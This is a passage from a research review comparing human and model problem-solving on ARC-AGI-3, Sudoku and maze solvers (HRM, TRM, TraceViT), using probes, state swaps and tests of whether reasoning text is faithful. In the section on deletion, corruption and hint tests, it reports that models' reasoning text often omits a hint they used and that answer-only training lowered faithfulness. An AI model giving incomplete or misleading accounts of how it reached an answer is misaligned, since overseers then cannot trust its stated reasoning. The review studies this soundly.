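A model that keeps only a few rules can reproduce this attachment to a first idea, because it may discard a rule before the evidence that favours it arrives. People became more attached to their first idea when they had to memorise other numbers at the same time, and cutting the model's pool from 70 rules to 20 had a similar effect. Limited memory is therefore a plausible explanation, although nobody has counted the rules a person holds.

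A researcher could run the same test on any solver by showing a model and a group of people the same observations in two orders and checking whether their final rules shift in the same direction. Both orders contain the same evidence, so the evidence alone couldn't explain a shared shift, though it could explain a shared answer.

### Games in which every action is a test

The interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 extend the 2-4-6 task to settings where nobody states the question. Each action can be a test, and the next frame is the feedback. To apply the same procedure, a researcher would record the player's beliefs about the rules and the goal before each action, the result the player expects, the actual result, and the player's beliefs afterwards.

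The official score records only the number of actions. The ARC Prize Foundation explains the calculation in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Ten people try each game. For each level, the foundation ranks those who finished it by how few actions they used and takes the person in the middle, or just below the middle if the number is even. The model's score on a level it completes is:

```
level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to 115%
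```

If the median person used 10 actions, a model that used 20 scores 25%, and one that used 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Reasoning between actions isn't counted. The baseline excludes anyone who failed a level, so on hard levels it reflects the more successful players.

By this measure, the best current models are at or near the human level. The scores reported earlier, 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, come from different harnesses. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the separate competition with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source system that runs offline.

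The main published analysis of models' mistaken beliefs covers weaker models. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), ARC Prize studied 160 replays together with the models' reasoning. Its staff wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. Both models scored below 1% on the private games. In one common failure, a model correctly noticed what an action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

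The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes two examples. GPT-5.5 compared the game ls20 to Breakout, an arcade game with a paddle and bricks, but ls20 was about key combinations. The Decoder adds that people who know Breakout would almost never make this mistake, which is plausible but could only be confirmed by asking players what they thought the game was. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with a false idea of what a click did. Winning gave it no reason to question that idea, much as being told that 8, 10, 12 fits a rule gives someone no reason to question the guess "even numbers".

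Some harnesses, like the one OpenAI replaced, discard a model's earlier reasoning after each action, so a model can also lose a hypothesis for reasons unrelated to evidence. If a model states a correct rule on one turn and a different one on the next, a researcher should check whether the first rule was still available to the model before calling the change a revision.

Newer models may leave clearer records of their hypotheses. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote game mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand to track the game's state. If these rules appear in saved notes, a researcher could see which ones changed after each action and compare those changes with what people say after the same action.

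### One person and GPT-6 Astra on the same boards

Zhang and colleagues' LongPuzzleBench, the set of long puzzle games discussed earlier, includes a closer comparison of human and model play, in which GPT-6 Astra and a person play from the same puzzle states. Its 114 levels form 16 objectives, most of which are a series of levels in one game at one difficulty. But the human data come from a single player, with one recording per objective.

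Astra and the person were good at different games. From the same position in the hardest level of Nut and Bolt, which involves sorting pieces into stacks, Astra changed the stacks 65 times, while the person needed 431 changes and 17 resets.

The result was the opposite in the hard version of Bolt Unscrew, in which players remove boards by moving screws into a few free holes. On the fourth level, the person and the version of Astra that could also run code both began by filling all four free holes and got stuck without removing a board. The person then changed the opening, removed 12 boards on the second attempt and finished the level on the third. Astra made the same kind of mistake in its first five attempts and finished on the eighth.

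The attempts show that the person and Astra made the same mistake, but the person changed the plan after one failure and Astra after five. Comparing revisions should reveal this kind of difference, whereas action counts would show only who was faster. However, one level and one person can't establish that people generally learn faster from dead ends.

A further experiment suggests why models can be slow to revise their hypotheses. When a board is lost, the game rejects every move, just as it rejects a badly aimed click. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 lost boards. In two thirds of the runs it attributed the rejections to its clicks, and it recovered in 8. When they told it that the board needed recovery, it recovered in 23.

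A solver can reasonably assume at first that it misclicked, but it should abandon that explanation after repeated failures. Suppose it is initially 95% sure that it misclicked and expects a new click to miss one time in five. Three more rejected clicks have a probability of 0.2³ = 0.008 if the board is fine, and 1 if it is lost. The solver's probability that the board is lost should rise from 5% to 87%. The person in the study was slow too, making a median of five transfers on lost Nut and Bolt boards before undoing or restarting.

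The model could recover from a failure without learning its cause. In later tests, 79% of retries from a restarted board ended in exactly the same dead end, and keeping the full history didn't help. GPT-5.6 Sol recorded the actions that failed but kept the belief that led to them. In all 24 of its written summaries, it attributed the failures to execution or missing observations and never mentioned running out of free holes.

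### Action counts, tests and dropped beliefs

Matching the number of actions people use is weak evidence of a shared strategy because many different routes have the same length. With five keys, there are 15,625 possible sequences of six actions. Two players could get the same score by using six actions each, even if one tests each key once and then heads for the goal while the other chases the wrong goal and reaches the right one by accident.

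Choosing the same tests is stronger evidence, since many tests are usually available and the choice depends on what the solver is trying to find out. But solvers who choose different first tests see different evidence, and after a few turns they are hardly working on the same problem. These later differences would raise an alignment cost even if the solvers revise their beliefs in the same way.

Researchers can separate differences in evidence from differences in revision by giving the model a person's history. In the 2-4-6 task, they would show it the person's triples and feedback one at a time and ask for its rule after each. Because the evidence is the same, any difference in the rules would come from how the solvers revise. Researchers could also pause at chosen points and ask both the person and the model which triple they would test next. For ARC-AGI-3, the public human replays could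 supply the histories, but they contain no stated beliefs, so new players would have to say what they expect at a few points. These questions might make people play more carefully, so a control group should play without them.

Some shared revisions are weak evidence that a model and people reason alike. For example, any careful solver drops "even numbers" after learning that 1, 3, 5 follows the rule. The solver's next hypothesis is more informative, because the evidence allows several. Suppose 60% of people move to "going up by two", 30% to "increasing" and 10% to "all even or all odd". Two people chosen at random would agree 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A model that always chose "going up by two" would agree with a random person 60% of the time, so judging by agreement alone would make it seem more humanlike than an actual person. Comparing the full distribution of replacements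 avoids this problem, provided the researcher runs the model many times.

Unjustified responses to evidence are probably the most useful for comparing how people and a model reason. If both drop a correct rule after the same misleading observation, or both keep a refuted rule for several turns, the match can't be explained by both following the evidence. A record of actions alone would usually miss this similarity, because a solver can hold the wrong rule and still make the right move.

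## Testing whether the visible steps are the ones the model uses

A model could hold on to the same refuted rules as people do and still reach its answer by a route that has nothing to do with those rules. To find out, researchers have to experiment on the model itself. It makes sense to run the cheap tests first:

1. Look at single puzzles before averaging over many.
2. Write down what the supposed strategy predicts, including a result that would count against it.
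3. Try easy cases that the strategy could not get wrong.
4. Change the step inside the model, then make a random change of the same size and compare the effects.

Researchers have gone furthest with HRM on Sudoku, where Wang and colleagues thought the decoded grids resembled depth-first search.

### Smooth averages and sudden answers

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tracked HRM's loss, which measures how far its prediction is from the solution, over its 16 segments. The average loss over the test puzzles falls smoothly, as if every segment improved the grid a little. But on a single Sudoku, the loss typically drops fast to a fairly low value, stays there for many segments and then falls to zero almost instantly, or stays above zero if HRM fails the puzzle.

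The average number of wrong cells can fall gradually even if the model solves each puzzle in a single step. Suppose ten puzzles each have 20 wrong cells until the model solves them, and the model solves one more puzzle in each segment. The average is 18 after the first segment, 16 after the second, and zero after the tenth, although each puzzle goes directly from 20 wrong cells to none.

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, found similar jumps in TRM. They ran it on 1,000 hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. On puzzles that one version solved after step 16, the state that holds the answer typically changed by 88% of its size at the solving step, compared with 24% one step earlier. The change at the solving step was the largest up to that point on 99.3% of these puzzles.

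### Predictions and easy cases

A sudden finish is consistent with depth-first search, because one wrong early guess can keep much of a grid wrong until the solver undoes it. More useful predictions are that a depth-first search should always fill a single blank cell correctly, never alter a given digit and never settle on a grid that breaks the rules.

Such predictions can also succeed. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) reports on a different recurrent Sudoku solver. If that solver makes deductions one after another, it should take longer on puzzles that need a longer chain of deductions. The correlation between chain length and how long the solver took was 0.85. This supports the idea but doesn't prove it, because longer chains may also make a puzzle harder in other ways.

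HRM did badly on easy Sudokus. When Ren and Liu blanked out one row or a single cell of completed grids, HRM kept the right answer only about 75% of the time. On one puzzle with a missing row, it had the right answer for two segments and then replaced it with wrong ones. In rarer cases, it failed at every segment on a puzzle with only one missing cell. HRM outputs the whole grid each time, so it can overwrite the given digits.

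Ren and Liu don't discuss the depth-first reading, but these failures are hard to reconcile with it. A program that searches for digits that fit would have no searching to do when only one digit fits. HRM might still do something like a search on hard puzzles alone, but then it would have learned a habit for one kind of puzzle rather than a general procedure.

Ren and Liu trace the failures to HRM's training, which used only extremely hard puzzles and corrected each segment separately. Each segment therefore learned to solve a hard puzzle in one go but got little training in leaving a nearly finished grid unchanged. Ren and Liu added a simpler copy of each training puzzle, with some blanks filled in. The retrained model no longer failed the simple puzzles or drifted away from correct answers.

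Accuracy on the hard test puzzles rose only from 55.0% to 59.9%, so most failures on those puzzles must have another cause. The repair also doesn't support the depth-first interpretation, because almost any sound method can fill in one blank cell.

### False fixed points and the case for guessing

Ren and Liu use *fixed points*, internal states that the next segment leaves unchanged, to explain the remaining failures. A fixed point is false if it decodes to a wrong grid. They reduced HRM's internal states to two dimensions, plotted the path for each puzzle and sorted the paths into four types.

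| Type | What the internal state does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | Reaches the solution in the first few segments | Right |
| Non-trivial success | Lingers in one place, then leaps to the solution | Right |
| Trivial failure | Wanders or oscillates | Wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | Settles on a false fixed point | Wrong |

In one example of a non-trivial success, HRM was run from many different starting states. When it started closer to the solution, it reached the solution in one or two segments. When it started closer to the false fixed point, it went there first and stayed for a long and varying time, sometimes permanently.

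To see what makes a wrong grid attractive, they counted its conflicts:

```
conflicts = sum of max(0, count - 1)
            over every digit in every row, column and box
```

A row with three 5s adds 2 to the conflict count, and a finished Sudoku scores 0. The false fixed point was at a shallow local minimum of this count. On the straight line from there to the solution, conflicts rose slightly before falling to zero, so a process that only reduced conflicts would stay at the false fixed point. Ren and Liu add that it would be premature to say HRM minimises this count.

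They call the process guessing because most segments make no lasting progress. HRM settles on the first fixed point it reaches, whether or not it is correct, and has no apparent method for finding another.

Ren and Liu also point out that extra attempts improve accuracy. Swapping digits consistently, for example turning every 3 into a 7 and every 7 into a 3, gives an equivalent puzzle. Taking a vote over the answers to nine such versions raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Adding the easier training puzzles and votes from ten saved versions of the model raised it to 96.9%. They argue that the number of attempts would matter less to a solver that reasons carefully.

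The argument from repeated attempts is the weakest part of their case, and the easy failures and long plateaus are better evidence. Careful people also repeat long calculations to catch slips. A depth-first search that tries digits in numerical order could also run out of time on one version of a puzzle but finish another.

The share of HRM's failures that end at a false fixed point is also unknown, because Ren and Liu sorted the paths by eye and give no counts for the four types. False fixed points do exist in some trained solvers. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives computer-assisted proofs for 51 selected cases in small 4×4 Sudoku models.

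By contrast, more than two thirds of TRM's apparent failures were unfinished runs. Of the 408 puzzles that the same version had not solved by step 16, it solved 283 by step 512. The remaining puzzles were no harder by the dataset's ratings, and the model's internal state kept changing on them until the end.

In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) found an intermediate case in several other recurrent solvers. Slow runs stalled near almost-correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with repeated digits or maze routes into dead ends, and then escaped. These places are *saddle points*, which draw the internal state in from some directions and push it out in others. A tiny change to the starting state could make a run take far longer. A person reading the decoded grids from such a run could easily see the escape as deliberate backtracking.

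### Information that the model may not use

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a cell breaks a rule, from a model's internal state. Researchers can use probes to check whether a model tracks what a person would. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, trained probes on HRM's states for Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI-2.

After the last segment, probes on the slow state were about 88% accurate at detecting whether a digit was repeated in its row, column or box. They were 95.7% accurate at detecting whether the predicted path through a maze was valid, and 97.2% accurate at detecting whether the rule in an ARC task changes a cell's colour. Rodrigues and Kang summarise the accuracy as around 90%.

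Any probe score needs to be compared with the score from always guessing the same answer. A probe for whether a Sudoku cell was correct reached 82.5%, but HRM itself gets about 82% of cells right, so a probe that always answered "correct" would do about as well on a typical sample.

A probe can also read information that the model never uses. To test for this, Rodrigues and Kang removed what the probe was reading. A linear probe depends on one direction in the internal state, which for each cell is a list of 512 numbers. If *w* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the intervention is:

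```
new state = state - (state · w) w
```

For a state of (5, 10) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), the product in brackets is 11, so the new state is (5 − 6.6, 10 − 8.8), or (−1.6, 1.2). The probe's output for this new state is zero, as it would be for any starting state. Rodrigues and Kang also removed random directions for comparison, because any change to the state might make the answer slightly worse. On Sudoku and mazes, removing the probe's direction had almost no effect and did no more harm than removing random ones.

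So HRM's answer doesn't depend on that direction, but HRM may still use information about constraints. Probes trained on the same Sudoku property from different random starts gave different directions, with an average similarity of about 0.71, where 1 means identical. The same information is probably available in several directions, so removing one leaves the others.

Rodrigues and Kang then tried a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks HRM's state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. With a differently trained HRM, each removal lowered accuracy by 29.6 points. They conclude that HRM spreads its computation across the state, but activity may also be a poor guide to which features matter.

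### Where the evolving answer is held

Changing a whole state had much clearer effects. Rodrigues and Kang did this in three ways and measured how much the share of correct Sudoku cells changed from about 80%, the level without intervention.

| Intervention | Slow state | Fast state |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it at a single segment | 7 to 26 points lower, worst at the end | At most 1 point lower |
| Freeze it from segment 1 onward | 9.1 points lower | Almost no change |
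| Swap in the state from another puzzle at segment 4 | 60.6 points lower | 2.3 points lower |

The most informative test is the swap. When HRM's slow state was replaced with one from another puzzle, its output moved towards that puzzle's constraints and even overwrote some of the given digits. For comparison, swapping the fast state disturbs the model in the same way but barely affects the answer. The slow state therefore holds the evolving solution on Sudoku, which supports Jolicoeur-Martineau's view that it is a draft answer.

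Deletion is a cruder test. Deleting the slow state at every segment lowered the score by 19.3 points, a smaller drop than when it was deleted only at the last segment. One possible reason is that late deletion leaves a nearly finished fast state alongside an empty slow one, a combination that would not normally occur in HRM.

The fast and slow states have different roles in mazes. Swapping in another maze's fast state reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from segment 4 onward, while swapping the slow state had little effect until the last segment. But deleting the fast state at a single segment never reduced the share by more than 4.5 points. HRM can probably rebuild a missing route from the maze it is given, but it keeps using a wrong one. Testing only deletion would therefore have made the fast state seem unimportant.

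This affects which grids are worth comparing with a person's. On Sudoku, decoding the slow state shows the draft HRM is working from. In mazes, decoding the slow state alone could miss much of the intermediate route. The trial update Wang and colleagues used also uses the fast state, so their maze pictures may show more of the route.

### Refinement or guessing

The two accounts of HRM agree on quite a lot, although Rodrigues and Kang describe its method as "constraint-aware iterative refinement", which sounds like the opposite of guessing. In both, HRM holds a complete provisional answer and keeps rewriting it. Both also find that its internal state settles when it solves a Sudoku. In solved runs, the size of each update fell from about 3.0 to 0.09.

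They disagree about whether each segment brings the answer closer. Rodrigues and Kang argue for refinement because the number of wrong cells falls steadily over the 16 segments and freezing the slow state does less harm the later it happens. Both results are averages over hundreds of puzzles. The ten invented puzzles would produce the same two curves despite their sudden jumps, because freezing the model after segment 3 would leave seven puzzles unsolved and after segment 8 would leave two.

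The evidence for the "constraint-aware" part of the name comes largely from the probes. Removing the directions they found made no particular difference, so the experiments don't fully support the name.

Rodrigues and Kang present their failed runs as a measured counterpart to Ren and Liu's false fixed points, but the runs don't quite fit that account either. The state kept oscillating, which is closer to Ren and Liu's trivial failure than to settling on a wrong answer.

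Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by finding, for each solved puzzle, the segment that removed the most wrong cells and calculating its share of the total improvement. Even refinement over 16 segments would give about 6%, and a single jump would give 100%. Ren and Liu's plots suggest an intermediate pattern, perhaps best described as an informed guess, in which HRM quickly produces a grid with few conflicts, then makes no progress until it jumps.

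### How far a disturbance spreads

Another kind of intervention tests how information moves between cells. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, added random noise to the internal state of one cell and measured how much the states of all the cells changed. Their score is the share of the total change that stays nearby:

```
locality = change in nearby cells / change in all cells
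```

"Nearby" cells are neighbours on the path in a maze, share a 3×3 box in Sudoku and belong to the same coloured object in ARC. The last column below shows the score expected if the change spread evenly.

| Model and puzzle | Locality in the slow state | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, mazes | 37% | 3% |
| HRM, Sudoku | 37% | 11% |
| HRM, ARC-AGI-2 | 62% | 38% |
| TRM, mazes | 58% | 3% |
| TRM, Sudoku | 19% | 11% |
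| TRM, ARC-AGI-1 | 75% | 31% |

For TRM, "slow state" here means the state that holds the current answer. In both models, changes to the slow state stay more local than expected of a global planner, although repeated updates can then spread them further. These results are evidence against the view that the slow state plans while the fast state works out the details.

As suggested earlier, a network may finish one object at a time simply because neighbouring cells affect each other. The ARC figures are consistent with this, which strengthens the case for a baseline that shuffles whole objects.

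The measure has some limits. "Nearby" appears to include the disturbed cell itself, so part of each score may come from added noise that never left that cell. This version also leaves out the constraints between Sudoku cells in the same row or column. Each figure comes from 30 to 50 examples.

### Deletion, corruption and hints

Researchers can run similar tests on reasoning text without access to a model's internal states. Suppose a model's text on the stack puzzle says "remove the top and bottom objects", and the test stack has objects of sizes 5, 2, 3 and 6. The stated rule removes the 5 and the 6.

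- In a deletion test, the researcher cuts that sentence, or everything after a certain point, and asks for the answer. If the model still removes the 5 and the 6, it didn't need the sentence to be there.
- In a corruption test, the researcher changes the sentence to "remove the two smallest objects" and lets the model continue. If it now removes the 2 and the 3, the sentence controls the answer.
- In a hint test, the researcher adds a remark to the question, such as "another solver removed the 2 and the 3". If the hint changes the answer but the text never mentions it, the text leaves out something that affected the result.

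*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes deletion, which tests whether the model needs its text, from corruption, which tests whether wrong text constrains what follows. As with internal states, each test needs a comparison, such as changing an unimportant sentence of the same length. The two rules must also give different answers for the test stack.

If deleting the stated rule doesn't change the answer, the result is ambiguous, because the model still has the demonstration pairs and may work out the rule again. Corruption tests have a different problem. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity to a change depends heavily on where the text states the answer. When the written answer conflicted with a model's own correct computation, the model tended to go with the written answer. If the text on the stack puzzle already contains a draft of the final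 grid, changing the rule above it may have no effect because the model copies the draft. The researcher should remove the draft before changing the rule.

Recent results suggest that reasoning text is often incomplete and that parts of it do little:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Hints | Reasoning models revealed that they had used a hint in 1% to 20% of cases |
| Faithfulness of 12 open models | 39.7% to 89.9%, depending more on training method than on size |
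| Training that rewards only correct answers | Faithfulness fell by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held up |
| Corrupting steps at different points | The effect disappeared after 70% to 85% of the text |
| Causal effect of individual steps in mathematics | 30% to 60% of steps had minimal effect on the answer |

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises the first four results, and Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports the last. The results come from different studies with different measures, so they can't be averaged into one rate. None of the studies used ARC puzzles.

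The hint figures show that a model's text usually doesn't mention a planted hint, but they don't show that 80% or more of its other reasoning is false. A person who glanced at a neighbour's answer might also leave that out of their explanation and still describe some of the steps they really took.

The corruption result bears more directly on the comparisons with people thinking aloud. If steps near the end no longer affect the answer, some of the sentences that researchers count there as "checks" may not be checking anything, even though they are worded as checks.

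Training may be part of the cause. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that rewarding correct answers encourages any text that helps produce them, whether or not it is a valid derivation.

### The objection to reading tokens as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that researchers should stop treating intermediate tokens as reasoning. In their view, an "aha" in the text doesn't show that the model has realised anything. The tokens clearly improve accuracy, but they may do so just as a well-chosen addition to the question would, regardless of what they mean to a reader.

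The main evidence in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam et al., 2026) comes from models trained on mazes together with the search logs of A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. Since A\* has exact rules, a program can check whether each log a model writes is valid. The validity of a log was only loosely related to whether the model's route was correct.

The researchers then trained other models on swapped logs, pairing each maze with the log for a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct logs, and sometimes better. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped logs, which suggests that a consistent pattern mattered more than a meaningful one. Further training that rewarded correct routes raised accuracy without making the logs more valid.

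The length of the logs was also misleading. On grids without walls, where A\* needs almost no search, a model trained on complex mazes often wrote extremely long logs and failed. The same kind of easy case revealed problems with HRM.

Kambhampati and colleagues limit their claim. They accept that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but say that this may be accidental and that users can't rely on it. They don't object to studying how the tokens help the model. Their claim also excludes a model's calls to outside tools, which have to mean something outside the model. It probably doesn't cover the programs and saved rules of the ARC agents described earlier either, at least where a computer runs them.

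Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, accept that the text isn't a faithful explanation but give the tokens a larger role. They compare a model to someone whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who, each time, can read a whiteboard and add one word to it. The whiteboard can't show everything the person thought, but it is all that carries over, so changing it can change what the person does next.

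The visible steps also may not mean what they appear to mean. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 but writes each number with 10 added. An observer sees 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and misreads every step, although the program depends on all of them. By this account, an edit that changes the answer proves that the model uses the text, but not that it uses the text's ordinary meaning. A corruption test gives better evidence that the model uses the ordinary meaning when the answer changes in the way the new sentence implies, as when "the two smallest" makes the model remove the 2 and the 3.

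The OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the model is "reasoning like a human would". He dismissed earlier negative results from Apple as a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. He may be right about those results, but while a correct proof shows that the model's process works, it doesn't show that the text describes that process. Outsiders can't check this with deletion or corruption tests, because the raw reasoning of these models is hidden.

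The maze experiments are also limited in what they show. They prove that a trace can help a model without being meaningful, so we can't conclude that the text is the reasoning just because it helps. But a model that learned from sensible explanations might use their content, even though using the content of mismatched logs would not have helped a model that learned from those. Finding out whether a particular model uses a particular step requires intervening on that step.

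### What each test can rule out

| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single puzzles jump while the average is smooth | Steady improvement in the decoded answers | Gradual work that the output layer can't decode |
| The model fails with one blank cell | A reliable general method for filling cells | A method that works only on puzzles like those in training |
| A probe clearly beats a constant guess | That the state lacks the information | That the model never uses it |
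| Removing the probe's direction does no more than a random removal | That the answer depends on that direction | Use of the same information elsewhere in the state |
| Swapping a state brings in another puzzle's answer | That the state is a by-product | Many procedures that could have produced it |
| Deleting a sentence changes nothing | That the model needed the sentence there | That the model worked it out again |
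| Changing a stated rule changes the answer to match | That the rule is only decoration | Other causes that the text omits |
| The answer follows a hint that the text never mentions | That the text is complete | That the stated steps also had an effect |

Most of the human traces come from ARC, but the state-swapping results come from Sudoku and mazes. Rodrigues and Kang left ARC out of those tests because its puzzles differ so much from one another. Swapping between two inputs of the same puzzle would avoid this problem. In the stack puzzle, a researcher could run HRM on one stack and, once the decoded grid shows the top object gone, swap in the state from a run on a different stack. If the final grid shows the second stack without its two end objects, HRM was using the half-finished grid. If it shows the first stack, HRM worked out the answer again from the input, and any resemblance between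 the half-finished grid and a person's drawing is little evidence of how HRM solved the puzzle.

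## Making steps readable and testing whether people can use them

Researchers can train a solver to produce intermediate grids that a person would recognise as steps, as Liu and colleagues did with TraceViT. An earlier section adapted TraceViT's alignment cost for comparing traces.

### Turning programs into steps

Training TraceViT required sequences of grids leading from input to output. Liu and colleagues considered recordings of people too scarce to supply enough, so they had GPT-5.5 rewrite existing programs as single actions. The original programs solve the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles but often make several changes at once. On the stack puzzle, for instance, a command that deletes both end objects would become two commands, with a saved grid between them.

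Each rewritten program had to reproduce the outputs of all 1,000 stored examples of its puzzle, and every intermediate grid had to be valid. Reviewers then looked at sample runs laid out like film strips and checked whether any neighbouring steps belonged together, whether any step combined several actions, and whether they could name each action. They judged the grids and ignored GPT-5.5's explanations, which might not match what the program did. A batch of 50 puzzles typically needed about a dozen corrections.

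This produced sequences for 270,854 of the 400,000 examples (67.7%), usually with two to nine grids each. For the rest, the model learned from the final answer alone.

These idealised solutions leave out backtracking and exploration, and they follow conventions that people may not share. They change objects one at a time, remove distractors in counting puzzles before showing the count, and include final changes of one or two cells in the last step. TraceViT therefore learns from examples that are more like a textbook's worked solutions than a student's rough work.

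### What milestone training changed

Liu and colleagues tested these milestones on the 400 ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, using the smaller of their two models. They trained it with and without milestones, and with and without two extra inputs at every pass through the network. One input summarises the demonstration pairs, which illustrate the rule, and the other tracks the objects in the grid.

| | Final answers only | Final answers and milestones |
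|---|---|---|
| Without the extra inputs | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| With the rule and objects at every pass | 63.9% | 65.5% |

Milestones alone made the model slightly worse, and helped only when it also received the rule and objects at every pass. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is a memory problem. In LoopViT, the design they built on, one internal state both stores the puzzle and serves as the workspace. Suppose a rule says to delete a small marker and then paint a large shape in the marker's colour. Training that pushes the state towards a grid without the marker may also erase the colour, which the next step needs. The extra inputs give the model somewhere else to keep such information.

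The explanation is plausible, but Liu and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. They could test it by checking whether the marker's colour is still readable from the state after the first step. They also added both inputs at the same time, so we can't tell from the results which one matters. The differences are small, about three puzzles for the 0.7-point drop and six for the 1.6-point gain, and the published settings list only one training seed.

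The benefit seems to depend on continued training with milestones. When Liu and colleagues dropped them after 40 of the 100 rounds of training, accuracy was 63.6%, about the same as with no milestones. Forcing the model to reach milestones at fixed intervals gave 64.4%, so letting it set its own pace probably helped.

The larger TraceViT scored 67.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 24.3% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 65.8% and 14.2% for LoopViT at the same size. The milestone comparison covers only ARC-AGI-1, so it is unknown how much the milestones contributed to the large gain on ARC-AGI-2.

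Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the decoded grids are readable. The evidence for readability is a few visualised examples, three of them in the main text. In one, the task is to fill three coloured boxes with patterns. The model clears the boxes in the first two passes and draws the patterns in the next three, which a person could easily follow. But selected examples can't show how often the steps are this clear. Before attempting a new puzzle, TraceViT also trains on that puzzle's demonstrations with only the final answers as targets, which could weaken its tendency to follow milestones. A useful next measurement would be how often reviewers can name a decoded step on a new puzzle without seeing the rule.

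### Learning from recorded people

Other solvers have learned from real human steps. Kim and colleagues summarise several trained on ARCTraj, the dataset of object-level edits. One kind, the *Decision Transformer*, predicts the next edit from the current grid, the earlier edits and the reward still to earn. Some versions also receive an estimate of the person's intention, the goal that a series of edits seems to serve.

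Decision Transformers with these intention cues scored 6 to 8 points higher than versions trained only on demonstrations. Another kind of solver, the GFlowNet, learns to generate many different solutions in proportion to how well they score. Adding information about which regions people select made its sequences 14% more diverse.

Kim and colleagues summarize these gains without a table of results, so it is hard to tell which puzzles the gains apply to. The accuracy ranges they list are wide, from 59% to 90% for Decision Transformers and from 10% to 100% for GFlowNets. They add that none of the solvers reaches human level on unseen ARC puzzles.

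They also conclude that the human data brought the solvers' internal reasoning closer to human strategies, but higher accuracy and more diversity don't establish that. Human edits might help simply because they show the solver which grids are worth visiting, and a program that generated sensible edits could do the same.

These solvers do have an advantage over TraceViT for anyone checking their work. The solver uses each edited grid to choose its next edit, so the visible grids are part of the computation. But a reader still has to guess why the solver chose a particular edit.

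### Why a trained match is weaker evidence

Human-looking steps are weaker evidence of how a model works if it was trained on human steps. Suppose that, without such training, solvers that work object by object match the order people work in on 80% of puzzles, and other solvers match it on 20%. A match on one puzzle then favours the object-by-object explanation by four to one. If training raises the figures to 95% and 90%, a match hardly favours either explanation.

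A trained solver could show the same steps as people without using them to reach the answer. On the stack puzzle, it might compute the whole answer in the first pass and store it in a part of its state that the output layer doesn't read. It would then decode a grid without the top object, and next one without the bottom object, because training penalised it for showing both changes at once. Swapping states between two stacks, as the previous section proposed, could help detect this.

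The maze experiments by Valmeekam et al. showed that a model can benefit from training on steps unrelated to the problem it is solving. A model trained only on routes solved 10.0% of new mazes, while one also trained on the search logs of unrelated mazes solved 83.3%. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* repeats this swap of unrelated steps with synthetic arithmetic problems, where a program can check every step, and the results are quite different on hard problems.

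| Test problems | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes of the type used in training | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Mazes of another type | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Arithmetic as long as in training (up to 15 operations) | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| Longer arithmetic (23 operations) | 58.0% | 17.4% |

The second row comes from a separate pair of models trained on mazes with randomly placed walls. In arithmetic, always answering zero would score about 15%, so the model with swapped traces was close to guessing on the longest problems. Within the training range, it solved nearly all problems with up to four operations but only about 20% of those with fifteen. It could apparently do short calculations without meaningful steps.

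So the maze result doesn't hold for every task. Sensible steps can matter when a problem is long enough to need them, though they don't have to be perfect. Models trained on lightly scrambled arithmetic traces solved 60.1% of the longest problems, about as many as models trained on clean traces, even though none of the traces they wrote passed the checker. A strict checker rejects a trace over a few misplaced words, so these traces may have kept most of their meaning. With heavier scrambling, accuracy fell to 27.8%.

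TraceViT needs the same kind of control. None of the seven versions Liu and colleagues compared was trained on milestones swapped between puzzles or reordered. If a version trained on reordered milestones also gained about 1.6 points, the gain would not depend on the sensible order of the steps.

### Checks that training doesn't cover

A comparison can stay informative if researchers keep some of the human data out of training and test the model in situations where copying wouldn't be enough.

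One option is to test the model on harder problems. When Valmeekam et al. tested a maze model on problems like those in its training, 87.9% of its correct routes came with a valid search log. On longer problems that share fell to 51.8%, and accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%. They conclude that the model had learned the style of the search algorithm without the mechanism. If TraceViT's steps resembled people's on familiar kinds of puzzle but much less on slightly longer ones, the same conclusion would be reasonable.

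Researchers should repeat such checks after any further training, because a model can lose readable steps as its accuracy improves. Rewarding a maze model only for correct routes raised its accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct routes with valid logs fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

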